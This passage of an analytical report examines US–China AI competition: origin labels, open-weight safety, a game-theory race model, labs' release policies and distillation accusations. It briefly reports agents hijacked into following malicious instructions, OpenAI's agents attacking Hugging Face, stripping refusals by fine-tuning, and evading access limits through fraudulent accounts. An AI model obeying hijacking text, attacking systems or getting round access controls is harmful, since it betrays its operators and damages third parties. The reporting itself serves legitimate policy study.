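A country label is easier to understand than a test report, so people may use it as a shortcut. In *The persuasive power of large language models*, Liu, Hinrichs and Kunst (2026) tested the effect of such a label. In April 2026, they had 403 US adults debate a chatbot over three rounds. Half the debates were about government surveillance and half about whether social media makes people stupid. Participants first read that the chatbot was either "DiscoveryAI", from an American company, or "ZhengheAI", from a Chinese one. All of them actually debated OpenAI's GPT-4o, which argued against each participant's position.

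The chatbot changed people's minds to a similar degree whether or not it was labeled Chinese, although Liu and colleagues had predicted that the label would make it less persuasive. Participants who thought it was Chinese did not argue back more. Before the debate, they had less "human-like trust" in it, meaning trust in its goodwill and integrity, but the same trust in its competence.

The experiment shows that people can distrust a model's motives and still be influenced by it. Liu and colleagues conclude that origin labels alone may offer weak protection against foreign influence. However, the participants could not choose their chatbot. A label might still discourage people from choosing a Chinese product, which would be the aim of a disclosure rule.

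A developer's nationality can also be a poor guide to its model's values. *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior* (2025) compared models' answers with national scores on a standard set of cultural dimensions and found that DeepSeek's models were closer to the United States than to China. Only OpenAI's GPT-4.1, when questioned in Chinese, closely matched China. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (2025) also found that American values persist in Chinese models. These findings are compatible with the evidence of censorship, since a model can have American attitudes to work and family and still refuse to discuss Tiananmen Square.

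Remler would reply that nationality is evidence. He argues in *Red Lines* that the most serious risks come from the political system behind the models, in which no company can refuse the Party. Nationality is a reasonable basis for suspicion where tests are weak, as they are for hidden triggers, but it is a bad substitute for good tests where they exist. In the summary of his assessment of seven Chinese developers, Remler writes that agents based on DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as American ones to follow malicious instructions. A month later, CAISI found that GLM-5.2, from another Chinese developer, Z.ai, resisted every public hijacking attack CAISI tried.

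*Red Lines* reached Chinese readers with the opposite bias. In September the news site Huxiu republished an abridged translation from the journal *Wenhua Zongheng* under the headline *美鹰派报告罕见承认“双线失守* (2026), which presents the report as a rare admission by American hawks that they are losing ground on two fronts. In a preface, the editors call the report a product of confrontational thinking, meant to persuade the American state to suppress China, and warn that it "does not represent objective facts".

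The translation still includes findings unflattering to China. It reports that DeepSeek's R1 refused harmful hacking requests less than half as often as two American models, although it describes them as requests "the American side" considers harmful. The preface gives readers a reason to dismiss that figure without checking it. Remler's purpose is openly political, and he recommends that the US government publish a risk assessment within 72 hours of each major Chinese release. But his purpose does not affect R1's refusal rate, which anyone in China can measure by downloading the model.

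### What a low price suggests

The Next Web suggests that headlines about cheap, capable Chinese models helped convince the public that China is ahead. The U.S. House committees see the same low prices as a threat, and titled their announcement "China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models" (House Select Committee on China, *Joint Investigation Report*, 2026).

The committees compare the models with telephone network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee warned that this equipment threatened American networks. Small and rural carriers kept buying it because it was affordable and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion program to replace it. The committees say something similar happened with drones from the Chinese company DJI. They fear that AI will be harder to remove, because people can download a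 model, rename it and build it into other products without disclosing where it came from.

The comparison is strongest on dependence, because a customer may have good reasons to choose the cheap product, while others bear part of the cost of replacing it years later. The comparison is weaker on control, because a network operator relies on the manufacturer for software updates and repairs, which give the manufacturer continuing influence over the equipment, whereas a downloaded model can run without any contact with its developer. Chinese models may also be easier to replace than the committees suggest, since DoorDash estimated that it could replace most of the ones it uses almost immediately.

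The report contains 12 recommendations. According to Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, they include:

- starting an American open-weight AI initiative
- setting a standard for where models come from
- creating an "AI bill of materials", a list of the AI components in a product
- barring Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure
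- testing Chinese models systematically

The committees also want the government to use American developers' open-weight products and give those developers access to federal computing power. Companies buy Chinese models because the models are cheap and work well, and these measures would address that.

A company can't fix a faulty model it doesn't know it has, so a list of AI components would help wherever the models come from. The ban is harder to judge. The committees found that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary tests miss. If they do, it makes sense to keep them out of a power station even when they test well. But a ban based only on country would still allow Nvidia's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, which attackers hijacked easily in Gray Swan's test. Testing every model used for sensitive work would catch that problem.

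### "Not a safe AI company"

The American side is also divided over safety. On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of scientists, lawyers and technology executives published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The statement concludes that Anthropic is "not a safe AI company". It accuses Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff.

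Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that the Center for AI Safety, the San Francisco nonprofit that organized the statement, criticized Anthropic on three grounds. It said the company warns about self-improving AI but presents it to investors as a core advantage, in February dropped its commitments to pause development unilaterally, and lobbied to weaken AI safety bills.

All three charges concern the company's conduct, not Claude's test results. They could all be true even if Claude were the best-behaved model on the market, so its low cheating rate does not refute them. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) ranked Anthropic first of nine companies but gave it only a C+. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, signed the statement. A person can consistently think that Anthropic is safer than its rivals and still not safe. However, someone who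 sees only the headline may conclude that Claude is more dangerous than a Chinese model, which the signatories do not claim.

Some signatories have a commercial interest. Thomas Wolf co-founded Hugging Face, whose business depends on open models, and Joseph Jacks founded OSS Capital, which invests in open-source companies. Igor Babuschkin co-founded xAI and now runs another AI company. Most of the others, including the psychologist Steven Pinker and the mathematician Peter Scholze, have no obvious stake, so self-interest is a poor explanation for the statement as a whole. But people can endorse a statement without investigating its claims themselves, so many signatures are not equivalent to many independent investigations.

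### Who gains from which belief

Closed developers gain if open-weight models look dangerous, because customers then have a reason to pay more for Claude or GPT and legislators have a reason to restrict the cheaper competition. Gupta, Fuller and Speer note in the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* that the leading American companies do not publish even their older models, in part because they fear distillation. The same companies are asking Congress for protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate on security. Gupta and colleagues propose giving a company this protection only if it regularly publishes capable open-weight models that have passed independent risk evaluations.

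Open developers gain if such warnings look self-serving. When the Future of Life Institute ranked the French developer Mistral last in its safety index, the company replied that the method penalizes open-source work. Mistral told Axios that its customers can build in the controls they need, and that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone is also a risk. Mistral had an obvious reason to object to its grade, but no open developer can meet the index's requirement on fine-tuning.

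If someone stands to gain from a claim, that is a reason to check it, but it doesn't make the claim false. As with censorship, the weight the claim deserves depends on how much more likely they would be to make it if it were true than if it were false.

Suppose a company would warn about a rival's model 90% of the time if the model were dangerous and 45% of the time if it were not. Its warning doubles the odds that the model is dangerous, which raises a 50% probability to 67%. Suppose also that an independent laboratory would report a danger 90% of the time if it existed and 10% of the time if it did not. Its report multiplies the odds by nine, so the warning and the report together raise the probability from 50% to about 95%.

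That multiplication works only if the two parties are unlikely to make the same mistake. A laboratory that reruns the company's test with the same settings may repeat its errors. Different tests run by people with different interests are stronger evidence. Irregular and the American and Japanese government institutes all supported Anthropic's main claim, that GLM-5.3 was a large advance in hacking. Their results do not confirm Anthropic's comparison of the model with Claude, which still rests mostly on the company's word. Outsiders can check warnings about open models more easily than reassurances about closed ones.

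### The safety case for open weights

Supporters of open weights argue that publishing a model's weights makes AI safer because outsiders can inspect the model, organizations can run it privately, and researchers can do work that closed developers forbid.

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Hall reports that the company first tried to investigate with commercial American models, but their safety restrictions prevented them from analyzing some of the malicious code. It therefore turned to GLM-5.2.

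Academics face a similar obstacle. Hanna Foerster, a doctoral student in computer science at the University of Cambridge, told Hall that some companies give special access to researchers who study defense, but that researchers who study attacks have a much harder time getting it. Anyone can study an open model without requesting access. But this helps only if someone inspects the model, and most organizations that download one will never examine its weights.

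The main reply is that a developer can loosen overly strict filters the next day but cannot undo a release. Being able to change course is valuable when the consequences are uncertain. This reply is strongest for misuse, because people who want to use a model for harm are the least likely to replace it with a safer version. It is weaker for accidental failures, because an honest company has good reason to install a fix.

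Holding back a model also keeps it from defenders and researchers. Ion Stoica, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, doubts that restrictions on American developers would keep similar abilities from criminals once other capable models are freely available. He is right that holding back one model achieves little if an equally dangerous one is already public. But his argument does not apply to the first model with a new and dangerous ability, which has no public equivalent yet.

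Hedlin (2026), in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, accepts that nobody can recall published weights, but opposes banning their publication because a ban would leave the market to Chinese developers. He wants the United States to build open models that lack dangerous abilities and have safeguards that are hard to remove. Under his proposal, the government would promise tens of billions of dollars to developers whose models met standards for performance and safety, and would pay only on delivery. It would also favor such models in its purchases. Closed developers could sell the right to distill their models.

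Hedlin also thinks American open models would make American warnings more credible. If the United States proposed safety rules for powerful open models while having no such models of its own, it would give up nothing, and China could see the rules as a pretext for crippling the Chinese AI industry.

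## How competition affects release decisions

Competition has influenced some release decisions, and the clearest case involving China is OpenAI's return to open-weight models in August 2025. OpenAI and Anthropic have also adopted rules that make some of their safeguards depend on what rivals do. But competition does not always lead to earlier or wider release, since Anthropic, OpenAI and Z.ai have all held back models or abilities while rivals were close behind.

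### What counts as competitive pressure

A developer is under competitive pressure when it acts differently because it expects a rival to do something. A company that rushes out a model to beat a competitor's launch has acted under pressure even if the competitor then cancels the launch.

Nobody can observe what OpenAI would have done in a world without DeepSeek, so the evidence is always indirect. There are four main kinds:

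- A stated reason, such as an executive saying that a rival influenced the decision. Executives know their own reasons, but they can pick the ones that sound best, and competing with China sounds good in Washington.
- Timing. A decision may closely follow a rival's release, but releases are now so frequent that almost any decision does.
- A written rule that makes a company's conduct depend on its rivals. The company adopts it before the occasion arises, so it can't be an excuse made up afterward, but the company may never use it.
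- A comparison with what the same company did when it was not under pressure. This comes closest to answering the question, although other things usually change in the meantime.

OpenAI competes with Anthropic and Google as well as with DeepSeek, so evidence that competition affected a release decision is not always evidence about competition with China.

### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, used game theory to work out how much safety teams would give up in a race to build the first very powerful AI. Their model has four rules:

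- Each team has some level of ability and chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- A team's score is its ability minus its safety, because precautions slow it down. The team with the highest score wins.
- The winner's AI works with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
- A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e. The number e measures how much the team minds losing. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

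Suppose the teams know one another's abilities, and the best team is ahead of the second by a lead of d. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can win only by cutting its own safety to just below s − d. Its AI would then work with a probability of about s − d, so winning this way is worth about s − d to it. Letting the leader win is worth s(1 − e). The second team gains by undercutting the leader only if

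s − d > s(1 − e), which simplifies to s > d / e

The leader's safety level can therefore be at most d/e, or 1 if d/e is larger than 1. Any higher level would give the second team a reason to undercut it.

| Lead | Leader's safety if e = 1 | Leader's safety if e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.3 |

With a lead of 0.3 and e = 1, the chance of disaster is 70%. If the teams mind losing half as much (e = 0.5), it falls to 40%. Halving the lead to 0.15 halves the leader's safety in both cases, which raises the chance of disaster to 85% and 70% respectively.

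In this version of the model, the best team always wins. The leader gives up safety only to deter the second team from taking a reckless risk, so the second team never takes one.

Armstrong and colleagues also found that the race becomes more dangerous when teams know more about their abilities. The table below applies their formulas to teams with e = 1 whose abilities are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2.

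| What each team knows | Chance of disaster, two teams | Chance of disaster, five teams |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's ability, not even its own | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own ability | 33% | 67% |
| Every team's ability | 42% | 67% |

Two teams that know nothing about their abilities take full precautions, because a small cut in safety is too unlikely to change which team wins. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take risks, and so does a leader that knows its rival is close. Adding teams makes each one less likely to win, so each has less to lose by taking risks.

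American and Chinese developers learn from tests by CAISI and Epoch AI how close they are to each other, which in this model would make the race more dangerous. But governments and customers also learn from these tests which AI systems are dangerous. Because the model leaves out that benefit, it is a poor argument for testing less.

The model also leaves out copying, because each team's ability is fixed. A real developer that sells access to its AI model or publishes the weights can help its rivals catch up, for example through distillation, so a leader may have a competitive reason to hold a model back.

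The race in the model also happens only once. Developers release new AI systems every few months, so a company that loses one round can win the next, and a company that causes an accident may lose customers in later rounds. Precautions can also help sales, since customers don't want an agent that deletes the wrong files. In the model, building an AI and releasing it are the same event, but a company can be the first to build an AI and then let only a few organizations use it.

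These omissions make the model useless for forecasting the chance of a disaster. But it also predicts that developers will take fewer precautions when their lead is small, and that prediction can be compared with real decisions.

### OpenAI's return to open weights

On August 5, 2025, OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b. They were its first open-weight language models since GPT-2, according to OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss* (2025). Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that without such a release the world would have built mostly on Chinese open-source models. NDTV reports that he called this one of several factors in the decision to release the models, but said it "loomed large".

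The timing and OpenAI's earlier behavior support Altman's account. OpenAI had not published the weights of a language model for about six years. In an early 2025 Reddit discussion quoted by the software developer Simon Willison, Altman wrote that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" about open weights, but that a new strategy was not the company's highest priority. DeepSeek released R1, Alibaba released Qwen3 and Moonshot released Kimi K2 between January and July, and OpenAI released gpt-oss in August.

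American politics may also explain why OpenAI released gpt-oss. In *Open weights and AI for all* (2025), OpenAI praised the White House's new AI Action Plan for supporting open-weight models and presented gpt-oss as a response to it. OpenAI also wanted to reach governments and companies that cannot send their data abroad. These motives are hard to separate from competition with China, because OpenAI described the models as a way to get undecided countries to build on "democratic AI" instead of "autocratic AI". At the launch, Altman said he was excited for the world to build on open AI created in the United States, according to Fortune (2025).

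OpenAI delayed its open-weight models several times for more safety testing and refinement, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's first new open-weight LLMs in six years are here*. To see what a criminal could do with the weights, OpenAI trained copies of gpt-oss-120b on specialized biology and hacking data until they no longer refused harmful requests. These copies did not reach the "High" danger threshold in OpenAI's safety framework. Three independent expert groups reviewed the method.

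OpenAI also asked whether the release would make open models much more capable in biology, and concluded in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that it would not. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open model with no malicious training scored close to the maliciously trained version of gpt-oss-120b.

Comparing a new model with those already available gives rivals another way to influence its release. The more capable the existing models are, the less danger a new one adds, so each release makes the next one easier to justify. A series of small steps could then lead to a dangerous model without any single step looking serious. The comparison probably did not decide whether OpenAI released gpt-oss, because the model was below the company's danger threshold.

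Chinese competition may have persuaded OpenAI to publish gpt-oss-120b, but the company kept its best models closed. On OpenAI's main reasoning tests, gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o4-mini, one of the company's smaller closed models.

### OpenAI's clause about rivals

Four months before it published gpt-oss, OpenAI revised its safety framework to cover the possibility that another leading developer might release a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. In that case, OpenAI may weaken its own requirements. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets four conditions. The company must:

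- confirm that the risks have really changed
- publicly acknowledge that it is adjusting its requirements
- judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm
- keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's

Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism. One worry is that companies will keep lowering their safeguards in response to each other. The fourth condition would prevent this if every developer followed it, because none could let its safeguards fall below those of the least careful company. But a single developer without such a rule could still lower the minimum for everyone else. OpenAI also decides for itself whether it has met the conditions.

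The clause is good evidence that OpenAI expects competition to matter, but it does not show that the company has weakened a safeguard. The motive may not be commercial. If criminals can already download an equally dangerous model, strict limits on OpenAI's version may inconvenience honest customers without protecting anyone.

OpenAI was still applying the framework in August 2026, when Chinese models were only months behind. *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. "Critical" is the higher of the framework's two danger levels.

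### Anthropic's dropped pause commitment

Anthropic's first safety framework, from 2023, committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place. Anthropic dropped that commitment on February 24, 2026. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) argues that a pause by one developer could make the world less safe, because developers with the weakest protections would set the pace and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

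Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, gave the same reason to *TIME*. According to Futurism, he said it made little sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic acknowledged that the situation it feared had not yet arisen. It changed its promise because of what it expected rivals to do, which fits the definition of competitive pressure.

The new policy includes rules about competitors. Two of them apply to "highly capable" models, which could do or greatly speed up the work of top research teams in fields such as weapons development or AI itself:

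- If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lasts only while Anthropic believes it has a significant lead.
- If Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk, it will match or exceed their protections, and delay if necessary.
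- If a competitor adopts a much better protection that Anthropic could match at a similar or lower cost, it will make a significant effort to do so, but it will not necessarily delay.

The first rule closely resembles the race model, in which a developer can take more safety precautions when its lead is larger. The other two show that competition can also spread good practice, a possibility the model leaves out. But none of the three commits Anthropic to a delay when it is level with a careless rival, the situation in which the model predicts the least safety. The rules about competitors remained in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

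Anthropic (2026) also gave reasons other than competition. Its tests often could not settle whether a model had crossed a danger threshold. In biology, for example, its models passed most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue that the risk was low, but it could not show that the risk was high either. It also cited slow government action and a political climate hostile to regulation, and it feared that one company could not meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organization RAND had found that protection against the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible".

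Competition makes that last problem worse. A company with no rivals could wait years for better security without losing its position, but Anthropic would fall behind if it waited that long.

*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research organization GovAI, describes another problem with the old policy. Anthropic had an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because crossing one could trigger expensive protections or a pause. The analysis also points out that the old commitment was weaker than many people thought. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency". From 2024, a footnote also let it do so whenever a rival was about to cross a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

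Anthropic used to promise strong future protections that it could lower if rivals did not match them. Now it promises weaker ones and will go further only if rivals do too or if it has a clear lead. It did not weaken the protections already in place. Williams and Freund had already doubted that Anthropic would ever pause, so the practical effect may be small. They did not object to the change overall, because they prefer an honest policy to a promise that the company would not keep. But they worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that the world has lost a possible warning, because a pause would have shown that Anthropic took the danger seriously.

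The obvious rival explanation is money, since a pause would have cost Anthropic sales and the company went public nine months later. Another possible explanation is threats from the US Department of Defense, which the headline of Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Rolls Back AI Safety Pledge* links to the change. The threats and the change happened at about the same time, but that alone does not show that one caused the other.

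Anthropic also said little about China in particular when explaining the change. The policy refers to "competitors" and "other frontier AI developers", which include OpenAI and Google. Anthropic might have made the same change if every serious rival had been American.

### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, four days after the British and American institutes reported that the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The UK AISI / CAISI report notes that Moonshot already planned to publish the weights by July 27. Moonshot could have delayed the release in response to the results, but the timing alone does not show that it ignored a warning to stay in the race.

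Competition may still explain why Moonshot kept to its date, since Z.ai and Alibaba were also competing for users of open models. But the timing would also fit if Moonshot wanted to keep a promise to its customers, or if it found the results reassuring because Kimi K3 was much worse at hacking than the best American models.

In August, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks, citing safety. During that time, it gave selected security partners access in controlled environments, according to Axios. Z.ai presented the model as a tool for defenders, but acknowledged that it could not control how people modified or used the weights once they were public.

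Z.ai's two-week delay was not much longer than Moonshot's ordinary schedule, since Moonshot had published Kimi K3's weights about a week and a half after the model's launch. Waiting also cost Z.ai little, because it was already selling GLM-5.3 through its own service and subscriptions costing $18 to $168 a month, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. During the wait, nobody else could host the model and undercut Z.ai's price. The delay was also a sign to customers that the model was powerful. Z.ai may have been sincere about safety, but a company interested only in profit could have made the same choice.

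The delay was also a small restraint compared with Z.ai's choices during training. Z.ai deliberately rewarded GLM-5.3 for finding security flaws, then advertised its score of 84.5% on CyberGym, a test of that skill. In Z.ai's comparison, Mythos 5 scored 83.8% and GPT-5.6 Sol 83.6%. GLM-5.3's ability to build attacks grew more than Z.ai had intended. If developers compete on hacking scores, they can make a model dangerous long before anyone decides whether to release it.

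Still, Z.ai waited even though Kimi K3 was already available and about as good overall, so the pressure to publish at once was evidently not overwhelming.

### Restricted access to Mythos Preview

Although Anthropic had dropped its pause commitment two months earlier, it limited access to Claude Mythos Preview to selected American organizations when it announced the model in April 2026. Shen reports that the model could find and exploit security flaws on its own, and also reports warnings that its reasoning ability could make biological weapons easier to develop. By restricting the model, Anthropic gave up sales of it to most of its customers.

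The race model can explain this because Anthropic had a lead. No Chinese developer is known to have had a model as good at hacking as Anthropic's in April. GLM-5.3 came close about four months later.

Other motives could have produced the same decision. A company short of computing power may prefer to serve only a few large customers. Restricting access also makes distillation harder, and calling a model "too dangerous to release" attracts publicity. These motives do not rule out a real concern for safety.

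OpenAI also restricted access to its models' hacking abilities, releasing them only to trusted defenders from early 2026, according to its president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic and OpenAI are close rivals, and each could have tried to win customers by offering what the other withheld. Both may have feared US government intervention or a serious attack that would damage the whole industry.

### Brockman's warning about open weights

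On August 17, three days after Z.ai launched GLM-5.3, OpenAI's Greg Brockman warned in *The Defender's Window* that companies had released open-weight models whose hacking abilities were only a few months behind the frontier. He expected the next such model, due at the end of August, to "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He did not name it, but his post linked to GLM-5.3, according to The Next Web's *Greg Brockman says OpenAI underestimated its own models' cyber skills*.

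If an ability will soon be available to everyone, restricting it only delays access to it. Brockman wanted companies to use that delay to find and fix their weaknesses before attackers could exploit them. His advice included giving security teams an AI agent, checking systems connected to the internet first and reviewing new code before using it. He reported that GPT-5.6 Sol found 13 problems on his simple website in about 15 minutes and fixed them in about an hour.

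Brockman had a commercial interest in this advice. He recommended OpenAI's coding agent and its program for trusted defenders, although he noted that competitors sold similar tools. He also had a reason to direct attention to other companies' models, because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face the month before. But he acknowledged the attack, and wrote that OpenAI had underestimated its models and was strengthening its safety requirements.

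The post is weak evidence that Chinese competition makes OpenAI less careful. Brockman expected a rival to release a dangerous model, which is the situation OpenAI's 2025 clause was written for. He argued that this was a reason to get AI to defenders faster, and did not propose weaker safeguards.

### Anthropic's training delay

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text. Amodei said the company would use the time to improve security and alignment, and that no incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before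 using each new frontier model for research on making AI more capable.

This decision is harder to reconcile with the race model. Anthropic's best public model, Claude Fable 5.2, was roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, so the company had no obvious lead to give up for safety. It may have had a larger lead in unreleased models, which outsiders cannot see. Anthropic may also have acted out of concern for its reputation. The announcement came 12 days after the public statement that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company", and 11 days after its shares began trading. A delay may also have set the company back less than it appears to, because smaller-scale research continued.

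The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave a median estimate in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two to three days, or about 5% to 7% of six weeks. One reason to expect a small effect is that other developers keep working while Anthropic waits. Another is that Anthropic's researchers can keep improving their methods, so the delayed training run may produce a better model.

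The delay can be useful even if it barely changes when dangerous capabilities arrive. Six more weeks of security work, for example, could prevent a theft of the model's weights. This does not settle whether such restraint mainly helps a rival.

### Beijing's choice

The Chinese government has to decide whether to keep promoting open weights or restrict them. Many observers thought President Xi's speech in Shanghai on July 17, 2026, settled the matter in favor of openness, but Webster disagrees. Xi did call for open source and sharing, but he then called for strengthening awareness of risk and keeping AI secure and controllable, and he ended by warning about loss of control.

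Webster also points out that the phrase Xi used for openness comes from the 2017 national AI plan, written before modern language models existed. The phrase then referred to sharing technology in general. He concludes that the government wants both openness and control and has not decided how to balance them.

Openness has helped Beijing compete with the United States. It has won users and investors for Chinese companies, and it let DeepSeek show that China was closer to the frontier than many people had thought. Cheap open models also threaten the high prices of American companies, and Webster thinks this threat may appeal to Chinese leaders who resent American chip controls. A ban on publishing weights would give up these advantages, so competition gives Beijing a reason to tolerate some risk.

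Chinese developers could have less reason to release their models openly as those models improve. A developer that trails the frontier gives away little by publishing a model, because foreigners can already buy something better, but one at the frontier would give its rivals an ability they could not get elsewhere, along with clues about how to reproduce it. Security concerns could also discourage open release if open models began to threaten Chinese companies or government systems.

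Beijing could restrict its developers in several ways, with different effects:

- A ban on publishing weights would stop new downloads inside and outside China. It would not affect the copies that people already have.
- Limits on foreigners' access to Chinese services would do little on their own, because hosts in other countries could still run any model with published weights.
- A rule for the most dangerous models could stop the release of a strong hacking model and leave most other releases alone.

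The approval system that China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October 2026 is the clearest sign of limits on overseas access. Open-source technology would get automatic approval, so the system would put little immediate pressure on companies such as DeepSeek and Z.ai. But the government could later exclude certain models.

A Chinese restriction on releasing weights would also give OpenAI less reason to publish its own. Altman said that OpenAI published gpt-oss partly because the world might otherwise build on Chinese models. Companies such as Airbnb could keep their current copies of Qwen, but they would eventually have to find a newer open model elsewhere or pay for a closed one.

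## The argument that the United States cannot slow down

Many American politicians and companies say that the United States cannot afford to slow AI development, because China would overtake it. The full argument has four steps:

1. Chinese developers are close behind American ones.
2. They would not slow down if American developers did.
3. A Chinese lead would be worse for safety or freedom than an American one.
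4. So American restraint would make the world less safe.

The most persuasive version of the argument is against the United States slowing down alone. Someone can believe that the world would be safer if both countries slowed down, and still think that neither gains by stopping first.

Different people have defended different steps. In their November 2026 report, the chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China write that it is no longer safe to assume a six-month American lead in areas such as hacking, and warn that the developers of Chinese models increasingly "answer to Beijing". Remler makes a detailed case for the third step, but his recommendations concern testing and monitoring Chinese AI, not the pace of American development. Anthropic used a version of the fourth step when it dropped its commitment to pause, but it referred to competitors in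 general. President Trump's adviser David Sacks used the launch of Kimi K3 to warn against regulation.

### How distillation works

The first step is well supported, since most estimates put Chinese developers four to eight months behind. *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?* (Chow, 2026) reported on July 22 that the lead had seemingly shrunk to weeks. A day later, British and American government tests showed that Kimi K3 was still far behind in hacking.

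The reason for the small gap matters as much as its size. Chow describes China's strategy as "fast following", and a follower that copies the leader may slow down when the leader does. The main dispute is about distillation, which works roughly as follows:

1. A developer collects questions that require the skills it wants, such as programming problems.
2. It sends them to a stronger model, the teacher, and stores the answers.
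3. It discards answers that are wrong or badly written.
4. It trains its own model, the student, to reproduce the rest.
5. It tests the student and writes new questions about its remaining weaknesses.

In the fourth step, the training software calculates a loss for each token of the teacher's answer:

loss = −ln(probability that the student gave to that token)

The software then adjusts the student's weights to reduce the average loss. The loss is 2.3 for a token the student gave a 10% probability and 0.1 for one it gave 90%. After enough examples, the student tends to write what the teacher would have written.

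*China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026) draws on a Reuters review of more than 300 Chinese papers, patents and other documents. In a 2024 project, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and had another OpenAI model translate them. They assembled 10,750 examples in two languages and used them to further train Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the attraction is getting repeated use out of one expensive query.

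A teacher model can also score many answers from a student model, and training then makes the high-scoring answers more likely. This way, the student can learn solutions that the teacher never wrote. But distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and it still requires advanced computing power.

### The accusations

In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not sell Claude in China, so the companies allegedly got access through resellers, one of which ran more than 20,000 accounts at once. Anthropic says it traced the campaigns through internet addresses, account data and, in some cases, information from other companies.

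According to Just Security, OpenAI made a similar accusation to the House Select Committee on China the same month, saying that DeepSeek employees had found ways around its access restrictions and were systematically collecting its models' answers.

On September 8, the National Security Agency, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency accused six Chinese companies in a joint advisory. The table combines Anthropic's figures with the agencies' claims as reported in The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

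| Company | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic | What the US agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Campaigns against Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok since late 2024 |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Millions of exchanges with Claude and GPT from mid-2025 |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Extraction of reasoning and training data |
| Alibaba | – | Distillation of Claude and GPT-5 in late 2025 |
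| StepFun | – | Extraction of reasoning and coding skills in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.ai | – | Billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus by mid-2026 |

The agencies called distillation "the core, not merely a supplement" of how these companies build models. They also said DeepSeek's well-known training cost figure of $5.6 million left out the cost of data obtained this way. They were more cautious about the Chinese state's role. According to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), they wrote that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is not an accusation that Beijing ordered them.

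When American officials complained about distillation at a meeting in Chengdu in July, Chinese officials called it a standard method. They said they were open to acting against intellectual-property theft but made no concrete commitments, according to a US official quoted by Reuters. PC Gamer's *White House's claim that China is engaged in deliberate industrial scale campaigns* reports that China's embassy had dismissed an earlier White House accusation as "pure slander".

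The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic also calls distillation "widely used and legitimate", but it objects to the fake accounts and to companies copying a competitor without permission. Distillation itself is not illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers from using their models' answers to build competing models.

### How much the followers depend on the leader

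Even if every accusation is true, the number of exchanges does not show how much the Chinese models gained. The 150,000 exchanges attributed to DeepSeek are less than 1% of those Anthropic counted, but 30 times the number of answers the Shanghai researchers selected. If Z.ai collected 10 billion tokens, they would equal about 0.04% of the 28.5 trillion it used to train GLM-5. But a carefully chosen answer to a hard problem can improve a model far more than an average web page can.

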